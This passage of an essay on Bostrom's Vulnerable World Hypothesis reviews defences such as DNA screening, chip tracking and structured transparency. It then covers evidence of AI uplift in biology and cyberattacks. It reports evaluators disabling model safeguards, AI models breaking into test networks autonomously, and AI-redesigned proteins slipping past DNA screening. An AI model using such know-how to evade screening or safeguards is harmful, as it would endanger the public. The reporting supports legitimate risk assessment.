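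But the statistics count actions, which don't directly measure the willingness that Bostrom's figure is about. One attack may involve several people, the police prevent some attacks, and someone who would press a button might never spend years learning to build a bomb. The residual also includes people who would act at some point in their lives, so it should be larger than the number who act in one year. The evidence therefore makes one in a million look high for people who want to kill everyone, but cannot rule it out for those who would destroy a city if it were easy.

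The exact share of people willing to attack matters much more for some weapons than for others. If each attacker kills a million people, reaching Bostrom's threshold for devastation takes 1,200 attackers, or about one person in every 6.7 million. Bostrom's estimate of the share could therefore be six times too high and the attacks would still reach the threshold. If only one person in 100 million were willing, about 80 attackers would kill 80 million people, well short of the threshold. With a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, even 80 attackers would be far too many.

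### When motive meets skill

Attacks have been rare partly because an attacker needs both the motive and the ability. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that an attack capable of ending civilization would currently be much easier for a group than for one person. But the group's members usually have to share the motive, and few ideologies can persuade several capable people to help end the world. A group's aims may also limit its choice of weapon. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few of its own revolutionaries, so it needed a weapon that would leave the planet habitable. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the chance that terrorists will cause human extinction or global collapse to be "extremely low" in the near to medium term.

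*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* draws a more worrying conclusion from the same history. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mainly to technical limits and argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If so, bioterrorism could stop being rare soon after the technology became easy to use. But nearly everyone in a rich country can get a car or a can of petrol, and hardly anyone uses them to kill a crowd. This suggests that motive is rare too, though a weapon that could destroy a city might attract people uninterested in smaller attacks.

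*Who Should We Fear More* models how skill affects the likely source of a biological disaster. An actor must complete a chain of steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one. Weak actors are far more numerous, but when there are many steps, the source is still likely to be a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

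As a simplified example, suppose that one state laboratory succeeds at each step of a task 90 per cent of the time, and that 1,000 equally willing amateurs each succeed 30 per cent of the time. If the task has ten steps, the laboratory has a 35 per cent chance of finishing, and the chance that any of the amateurs finishes is below 1 per cent. If it has three steps, the laboratory's chance is 73 per cent, but we should expect about 27 amateurs to finish. A technology that removes a few difficult steps can therefore turn a danger from a few governments into a danger from a large population.

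This gives some support to both sides of a dispute over which attackers deserve the most attention. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who both argue that people pay too much attention to a lone terrorist with a virus and too little to states and terrorist groups. The model supports their view while biological weapons remain difficult to make, but if making them took far fewer steps, the lone attacker would become a much greater concern.

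### Does protection keep pace?

Whether easier attacks lead to devastation also depends on how quickly defences improve. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the governance of technology, have argued that technologies often favour attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest heavily.

A simple model of software security shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance *p* of finding each one. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. The expected number of these is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half.

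| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

In the model, progress helps the attacker at first and the defender later. But if one usable flaw is enough for a catastrophe, the defender has to find nearly every flaw before the world is much safer. The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws that the defender can repair immediately. New software would add more flaws, and people cannot repair a city or an immune system with a software update. Bostrom suggests that there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons, in which case "easy nukes" would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

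Defences can also become targets. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe "existential spoilers", attackers who sabotage humanity's protection against some other danger, for example by disabling a mission to deflect an asteroid. Sabotage usually takes less skill than creating a catastrophe, but it works only if the danger is imminent and nobody can repair the damage in time. A civilization that relies on one elaborate defence would therefore be fragile in Manheim's sense, even if the defence worked perfectly under normal conditions.

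Civilization can survive indefinitely only if the risk of catastrophe falls quickly enough. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a century, civilization has a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, civilization has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk falls more slowly, to half its original level in the second century, a third in the third, and so on, civilization has a 47 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years, but catastrophe is still certain eventually.

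Economic growth produces new dangers, but it also makes people better able to pay for safety. Bostrom cites the economist Charles Jones, who in 2016 examined how a rational planner would balance growth against safety when some innovations can shorten lives. It makes sense to spend more on safety as incomes rise, partly because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, while staying alive matters at least as much as before.

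For example, suppose people value a year of life at four years' spending, and each doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being. If they became sixteen times richer, they would value a year of life at about 6.8 years of their new, higher spending. They should then be willing to give up a larger share of their income for the same reduction in risk. That willingness could slow growth or redirect research towards protection, but it would help only if protection were possible and people recognized the danger in time.

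A planner counts the benefits to everyone, whereas states in the semi-anarchic default condition may count only their own. Suppose a defence costs $10 billion and is worth $50 billion to the world, and one state would receive a tenth of the benefit. That state would refuse to pay for it alone, since it would spend $10 billion to gain $5 billion. If growth raised the defence's value to $200 billion and the cost stayed the same, the state's share would be $20 billion, and it would build the defence without any global agreement. If the cost also quadrupled, to $40 billion, the state would still refuse.

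## Proposals for protection without total surveillance, 2021 to 2026

Bostrom suggests starting with much milder measures than the High-tech Panopticon. Governments could track the equipment and materials that dangerous biology requires, make suppliers check their customers, and improve protection for whistleblowers. Funding bodies could ask whether a finding would reduce the skill a bioterrorist needs. But he warns that this protection "covers only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary".

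To answer that reply, a proposal has to work against black balls that nobody has thought of, and keep working as technology spreads. None of the proposals made since 2021 clearly does both. Several would still delay the danger, or reduce the amount of surveillance a frightened government might want.

### Mapping the space of technologies

Ćirković argues that Bostrom addresses dangerous technologies too late, after they have been invented. The three features of the semi-anarchic default condition all concern what people do with a technology once it exists, not how they come to invent it. Because Bostrom's urn metaphor treats invention as random, he is left with policing the results. Ćirković's map of technologies is meant to identify the black balls early, so that people can avoid inventing them.

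The complaint is only partly fair, because Bostrom's modified urn, with its textured and connected balls, has a structure people could study. He adds that the urn must be shaped like a tube, since no society has both jet planes and flint axes. But he uses the structure only to argue for slowing some research, and doesn't propose studying it systematically.

Ćirković imagines a map of technologies like the "tech tree" of a strategy game, in which each invention unlocks others. He thinks such a map is possible because engineers develop, test and improve every technology in steps they can explain in terms of neighbouring technologies. For machines nobody can build yet, he would use exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics allows. Forecasters already use patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations, and one group has developed a way to choose between such methods for the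 aerospace industry. These efforts cover one technology or industry at a time. Ćirković takes his picture of a complete map from Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Lady of Mazes*.

He considers the objection that the task is too complex, and replies that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. This reply is weak, because past mistakes about other problems are little evidence about this one. Ten thousand technologies can form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. These combinations matter because, as Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?*, several moderately worrying discoveries can together produce something much worse.

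Ćirković doesn't address the other objection, that the map would help attackers, and there is a worrying precedent. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. According to Nielsen, the published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. They had no fissile material, but if a black ball needed only common ingredients, a similar hint might be enough for someone to make one. Leaving out the details would help, but a region marked "keep away" would still show attackers where to look.

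A map would be most valuable against a Type-0 vulnerability, where the problem is that nobody has noticed the danger. It would also warn of the other types, but somebody would still have to keep every laboratory and state out of the dangerous branch, and Ćirković leaves open how to do that. His proposal could therefore make policing and governance much better targeted, and perhaps much narrower, but it would not replace them.

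### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a different approach in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls the approach d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It adds to Bostrom's differential technological development the condition that protective technologies must not give more power to a central authority.

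In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) thinks free societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He gives Bostrom's "freedom tag" as an example of the centralized control he wants to avoid, and objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. As evidence, he notes that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the Covid virus spreads through the air. He also thinks research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, though its origin remains in dispute.

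He illustrates the alternative with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has helped stop two earlier outbreaks. Buildings filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the new virus after a software update, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends in two months without central monitoring of individuals.

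These measures could plausibly stop outbreaks of some diseases. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, filters halve this to two, and 60 per cent of people then stop passing the virus on. Each case then produces an average of 0.8 new cases, so the outbreak dies away. If each person would normally infect 15 others, as with measles, the same measures still allow three new cases for each existing one, and the filters would have to remove more than 83 per cent of transmission to end the outbreak. Even if the defence succeeded, it wouldn't save the people an attacker exposed directly.

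Defensive acceleration applies mainly to Type-1 attacks and to accidents with pathogens. Buterin also includes protection against hacking and disinformation, and cheap solar power and batteries, which could help with a Type-2b problem such as "worse global warming". Defences such as air filters would work against many pathogens that nobody has yet imagined, but not against a nuclear explosion. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the hardest cases "dominant recipes for ruin", which are extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have invented. A cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth would be one, though he finds it implausible and worries more about self-replicating machines. The only protection in such cases may be to stop the research.

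It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. A better defence on one side can therefore create the temptation that Bostrom fears in Type-2a vulnerabilities. Vaccines seem safer, but an attacker that has vaccinated its own population can use the disease as a weapon. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could reduce the danger from nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on it as defensive. He wants funders to seek independent opinions and to reassess each line of work regularly.

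### Who pays for protection

Nielsen argues that neither Bostrom nor Buterin solves the problem of getting someone to develop a protective technology, even when everyone agrees that it is protective. This is part of his wider alignment problem, which is how to align the market with differential technological development so that safety doesn't depend on altruism alone.

In his account, markets supply safety well when a product quickly and visibly harms the customer. Airlines lose passengers if their planes crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over other people. Refrigerators show both effects. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer for customers but damaged the ozone layer. Du Pont, the largest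 producer of chlorofluorocarbons, had spent more than a decade looking for substitutes and eventually supported the international phase-out, partly because it expected to sell them.

Legal liability is one way to correct the incentive. Buterin would hold the users of AI liable, and also the companies that develop it or offer it as a service, since the companies are better able to pay. His most unusual suggestion is to hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners everywhere a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

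Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because nobody can pay for them. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $1 million, since it can lose no more than it has. The other 99.9 per cent is a risk externality. A government could tax the company in advance for the full expected damage, but only if it could estimate the probability.

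Buterin also wants better ways to fund things that benefit everyone but that companies cannot easily sell. He notes that people are bad at judging large totals. In one well-known study, participants offered roughly $80 to save birds whether 2,000 or 200,000 were at risk. His scheme, "deep funding", therefore asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models fill in the comparisons jurors have no time to make, and the scheme gives weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers. This might fund neglected software fairly, but donors would still have to provide the money.

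Buterin's original essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to create a programme for defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours. But Nielsen observes that the essay doesn't specify how markets would have to change. Taxes and subsidies suit Type-2b vulnerabilities best, because they alter the small private gain that tempts so many people. They would hardly influence the apocalyptic residual, and a worldwide tax would require global governance.

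### Structured transparency

Where some monitoring is unavoidable, its designers can limit what anyone learns from it. Bostrom suggests structured transparency as the safeguard for surveillance, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) develops the idea in detail. Under its definition, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules set in advance about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

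Ordinary monitoring protects privacy less well than the dog does, for three reasons. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Useful facts also come bundled with private ones, so a video that shows whether a suspect was on a street also shows everyone else who was there. And a supervisor appointed to prevent abuse sees more than the people being supervised, so someone must supervise the supervisor. Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts.

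1. Input privacy means that whoever processes the information cannot read it, as a sealed envelope keeps a letter from the postal service.
2. Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot work backwards to the private data behind it.
3. Input verification shows that the data came from a trusted source, as a signature does.
4. Output verification shows that nobody tampered with the processing.
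5. Flow governance prevents anyone from changing the rules without the agreement of the right parties, like a deposit box that needs several keys.

Much of the technology exists. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data that stays encrypted, though even simple tasks require heavy computation. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties, which need less computing power but must exchange many more messages. In 2020 Trask and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. *Syft 0.5* (2021) describes a platform designed to fill that gap, particularly for machine learning. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same tools to AI and argues that they would let small organizations audit information they cannot see. Such audits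 would help with the problem of how to oversee the supervisor.

These tools enforce whatever rules people choose, including bad ones, and Trask and colleagues deliberately do not address which rules to choose. The tools also do not make monitoring more accurate. If software mistakes a hobby for a plot, encryption protects the hobbyist's privacy only until the false alarm. Structured transparency could make preventive policing against Type-1 attacks less open to abuse and help rival states verify an agreement in a Type-2a case. It is a way to build Bostrom's remedies more safely, so it covers only the vulnerabilities that the monitoring itself covers.

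### Provably beneficial surveillance

In his 2023 notes, Nielsen considers a more ambitious version of this aim. He asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He calls such a system "provably beneficial", by which he means that it offers very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

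He is struck by how little harm large technology companies seem to have done to individuals with the data they hold. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen. He doesn't offer Apple as a model, and the comparison proves little, because Apple can't imprison people and so has fewer ways to harm them. But the comparison leads him to ask what makes some surveillance less abusive. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives, and face no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

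He has become no more confident that it can be done. In January 2024 he called the idea speculative and expected surveillance to increase risk by default. In *Which Future?* he asks whether humane values can be built into surveillance by design, and answers "Not with current understanding". He does name some promising components, including encrypted screening of DNA orders and a physical form of zero-knowledge proof, which could let a nuclear inspector confirm something about a warhead without learning its design.

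Provably beneficial surveillance is still a research goal, and nobody has a design to build. Such a design would address Type-1 vulnerabilities more generally than any other proposal here. It would provide the preventive policing Bostrom argues for, without much of what makes such policing frightening.

### Screening DNA orders

Monitoring can also be limited to a bottleneck, a point that most attackers would have to pass. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders by comparing each sequence with a list of dangerous ones, checking who the customer is, and referring suspicious cases to an expert. This protects against some biological Type-1 attacks without surveillance of the general public.

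In the United States, a federal framework issued in 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. It covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and this minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, of 5 May 2025, gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers with robust screening, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

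Screening requirements tied to federal funding don't cover privately funded buyers, and an attacker can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen. Screening by suppliers with 80 per cent of the market may therefore stop far fewer than 80 per cent of determined attackers. An attacker might also split a sequence among several suppliers so that none sees enough of it to be suspicious. An attacker who makes DNA on a benchtop machine could avoid suppliers' screening, unless the machine screens sequences itself.

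Screening software can also miss a disguised sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Several screening tools missed many of the redesigned versions. After updates, the tools caught an average of about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. If each new version had an independent 3 per cent chance of passing screening, an attacker would need 23 attempts for an even chance of getting one through. Repeated refusals might expose the attacker, but only if suppliers shared information about them, and a version that passed might not work.

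Screening is a clear example of what Bostrom meant by a partial measure. It covers one route to one kind of weapon, and cheaper machines will probably make it less effective. Because it is inexpensive and intrudes very little, its limits are a reason to add other protections rather than abandon it.

### Tracking AI chips

The most capable AI models require large numbers of specialized chips that few companies can make. Nielsen reports that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing the chips' circuits, and that replacing it might take well over a decade. Governments that control the supply of these chips and machines can slow a rival, or possibly enforce an agreement, so chip tracking is mainly relevant to the Type-2a race described in Bostrom's note 29.

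The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China but has had trouble tracking them after their first sale. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The 2025 action plan recommended exploring location checks on the chips themselves. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring such checks for export-controlled chips.

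A trusted server can check an AI chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The chip signs the reply with a key that never leaves it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel faster than light. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built location software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check is of little use against smugglers, and even a compulsory one would not show what a chip is being used for.

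If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips and keep their own running, and it would be hard to exempt an army. He prefers this to one country winning the AI race and then imposing limits on the others.

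Each of the three bodies could stop the world's largest AI systems by refusing to sign, or by accident if its signature were late. If each body independently signed on time in 99.9 per cent of weeks, the chance of a full year without an accidental shutdown would be about 86 per cent. A short grace period would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but each body would still have a veto. The great powers would also have to agree to create the system, and that agreement would itself be much of the global governance that Bostrom thinks is missing.

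Buterin accepts that both liability and the pause are temporary. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He criticized a Californian AI bill on similar grounds, because its rules depended on training costs and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had soon achieved very good results for $6 million. Once dangerous systems run on ordinary computers, tracking industrial chips no longer covers everyone who could run one, and a Type-2a problem may become a Type-1 problem.

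### Using the time: resilience

That delay is useful only if people use it to prepare. Supporters of resilience want society to get ready for a technology's harmful uses while few people are capable of them, so that they do less harm once the capability spreads. By Buterin's rough figure, the world would have five years between the first dangerous system and the point when laptops can run one.

Nielsen's model is fire safety. Societies protect buildings from fire rather than trying to make matches that can't burn down houses. As of 2014, fire safety in the United States cost more than $300 billion a year, or nearly 2 per cent of the country's GDP. That is a larger share than Bostrom supposed the High-tech Panopticon might cost the world. For biology, Nielsen mentions securing whole buildings against airborne disease. He notes that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple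 of the price of property in San Francisco, at roughly $1,000 per square foot. A more speculative idea, from the biotechnology executive Hannu Rajaniemi, is a wearable device that detects a threat and adjusts the immune system in real time.

Resilience can determine whether a weapon is a black ball. If a weapon would kill a million people per attack, saving nine in ten of them would raise the number of attacks needed for civilizational devastation from 1,200 to 12,000. Resilience doesn't require the government to know who the attackers are, and filters and emergency stocks also help in an accident or a natural epidemic. Countries can begin without an international agreement, although a disease that one of them fails to control may still reach the rest.

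The protection therefore lasts longer than a bottleneck and covers more cases, including some that nobody has foreseen. Bostrom's reply still partly applies. In "easy nukes", people would have to disperse their cities or move underground. If a pathogen could kill billions after one release, saving nine out of ten of those people would still leave hundreds of millions dead. Nielsen also points out that new dangers can appear as fast as research moves, while defences that involve a whole society move at the pace of its institutions. Building codes took generations to develop, and five years may not be enough to rebuild the ventilation of a single large city.

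## What advanced AI has shown about the hypothesis, 2022 to 2026

How long the world has to prepare depends on how fast dangerous abilities appear and how fast they spread. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, AI has provided some evidence about both. It has also provided evidence about whether rivals hold back, whether states cooperate, and whether authorities can stop a harmful act in advance, which also matter to Bostrom's argument.

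Nearly all of this evidence comes from research on subjects other than the VWH, so applying it to Bostrom's premises takes some inference. Four years of results can show whether a skill is spreading, but not what will be possible at some later level of technology, which is what the hypothesis is about.

### Biology on a computer

AI could contribute to a Type-1 vulnerability by giving untrained people expert knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested more than 30 leading models since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, biologists with doctorates scored only about 38 per cent on a set of open-ended biology questions. The models of 2022 scored lower than the biologists, some models scored higher in 2024, and by 2025 the best were beating the biologists' score by up to 60 per cent.

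AISI also asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The probability of success rose by a smaller factor. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be one to four, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* treated the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities when it described success as almost five times more likely.

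Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered many written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each usually did one longer task, either with AI or without it. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

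Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were probably not getting all the help available.

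AI made no clear difference on one long virology task. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the answer. If they are right, much of what AI gave the novices was existing knowledge that was hard for them to find.

### Biology in a laboratory

A person can know how to do a laboratory task and still fail to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each could use a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off.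 The other 76 had only the internet.

Together, the tasks imitated the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction, and assessed the samples without knowing which group produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

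| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy over all computer tasks | about 5% | about 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues: score on one virology test | 5% | 28% |
| Hong and colleagues: success at growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Hong and colleagues: completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row represents five people without AI and four with it, so it is no evidence that AI made anyone worse and only weak evidence that it made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. When they later pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible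 range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight decrease in success and a large increase.

Two smaller results suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and AI users who succeeded in growing cells did so sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 (METR 2026). The trial's result surprised many people in the field. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 people with a strong record in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. They overestimated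 both groups, and the AI group by much more.

One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice. If that were the only obstacle, better chatbots would do little to remove it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another cause. In the DNA task, the trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people began their last attempt with the right materials and a method that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

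That is a success rate of 41 per cent among people who had a sound plan. Others might succeed less often even with a sound plan, because the people who chose the right materials may also have been the most careful at the bench. But a computer could solve the problem of choosing materials, and the models of 2025 often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. So the trial probably understates what a novice could do with a current model, but nobody can say by how much until somebody repeats it.

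Modest help can also compound over a long project. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about 1.24 times as often as the internet group. If a project had ten steps, each as hard as growing cells, and AI helped equally and independently with all of them, the chance of finishing would rise from about 0.3 per cent to 2.4 per cent, nearly nine times as high. No such effect appeared across the trial's three core tasks, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

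None of these studies shows that a Type-1 vulnerability exists. The participants made nothing dangerous, and they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a single project, all of which an attacker would have to do. But Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" involves five semi-skilled people working for a year, while Hong and colleagues tested individual beginners for 156 hours each, so the trial offers very little reassurance about a small team with some training. The studies do establish that the need for specialist knowledge, one of the barriers that have kept the number of capable people small, is falling.

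### Attacks on computer networks

AI has advanced faster in computer security, where the whole task takes place on a computer. AISI found that models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024. By 2025 they completed half, and one model had finished tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of task a model could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its previous estimate of every eight months.

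AISI also builds simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One involves 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

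That network contained weaknesses that its designers had put there for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test of two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For this test, AISI built a network with no deliberate way in and had its design reviewed for security. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, and that an older OpenAI model failed every time.

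Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also lists the limits of the test: AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model this way, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intruder in the first hour and disconnect the machine.

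Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that AI models still cannot compromise the hardest targets. It describes attacks on real software and hardware, graded by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for the older model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out its "Critical" level, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

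Low cost may matter as much as skill. If alert defenders cut an attacker's chance of success to 1 per cent, a hundred independent attempts at $50 each would cost $5,000 and still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because defenders learn from the ones they catch, but defenders would have to catch and learn from nearly all of them.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. The tests measured only attacks, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from a better model.

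This evidence also bears on Type-1 vulnerabilities, since it shows that a skill that once took many years to learn can become easy to acquire within a few months. It is much less informative about devastation, because a break-in at one company is a familiar kind of crime and falls far short of Bostrom's threshold. No test has measured whether AI could cause harm on that scale, or how quickly people could restore the systems they depend on.

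### How quickly the ability spreads

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and block users who make them. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model, because anyone can then download them, remove the safeguards and use the model in private. The time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore one measure of how long only a few people can use a dangerous new capability.

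AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the delay before open models match closed ones at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. The length of task that the best models could manage was doubling every 4.7 months, so open models could manage tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the best models could.

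OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models continued to trail closed ones by the same delay, they would reach its level between January and April 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because its comparison did not cover closed models' large jumps from April 2026 onwards. The delay on long tasks, which matter more for a real attack, was at the upper end of the range. The comparison also covered only computer security, so open models may be further behind or closer in biology.

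This gap of months is much shorter than the five years Buterin expected between a supercomputer's abilities and a laptop's. The two periods are not directly comparable, because a large open model still needs expensive machines, but a small group can rent them. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. For dangers that come through software, the time to build defences may therefore be closer to half a year than to five years.

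### Racing and restraint

Competition between developers creates a Type-2a vulnerability only if it pushes them to take risks, as it does in the 2013 race model. AI companies compete, but that alone doesn't show that competition makes them cut precautions.

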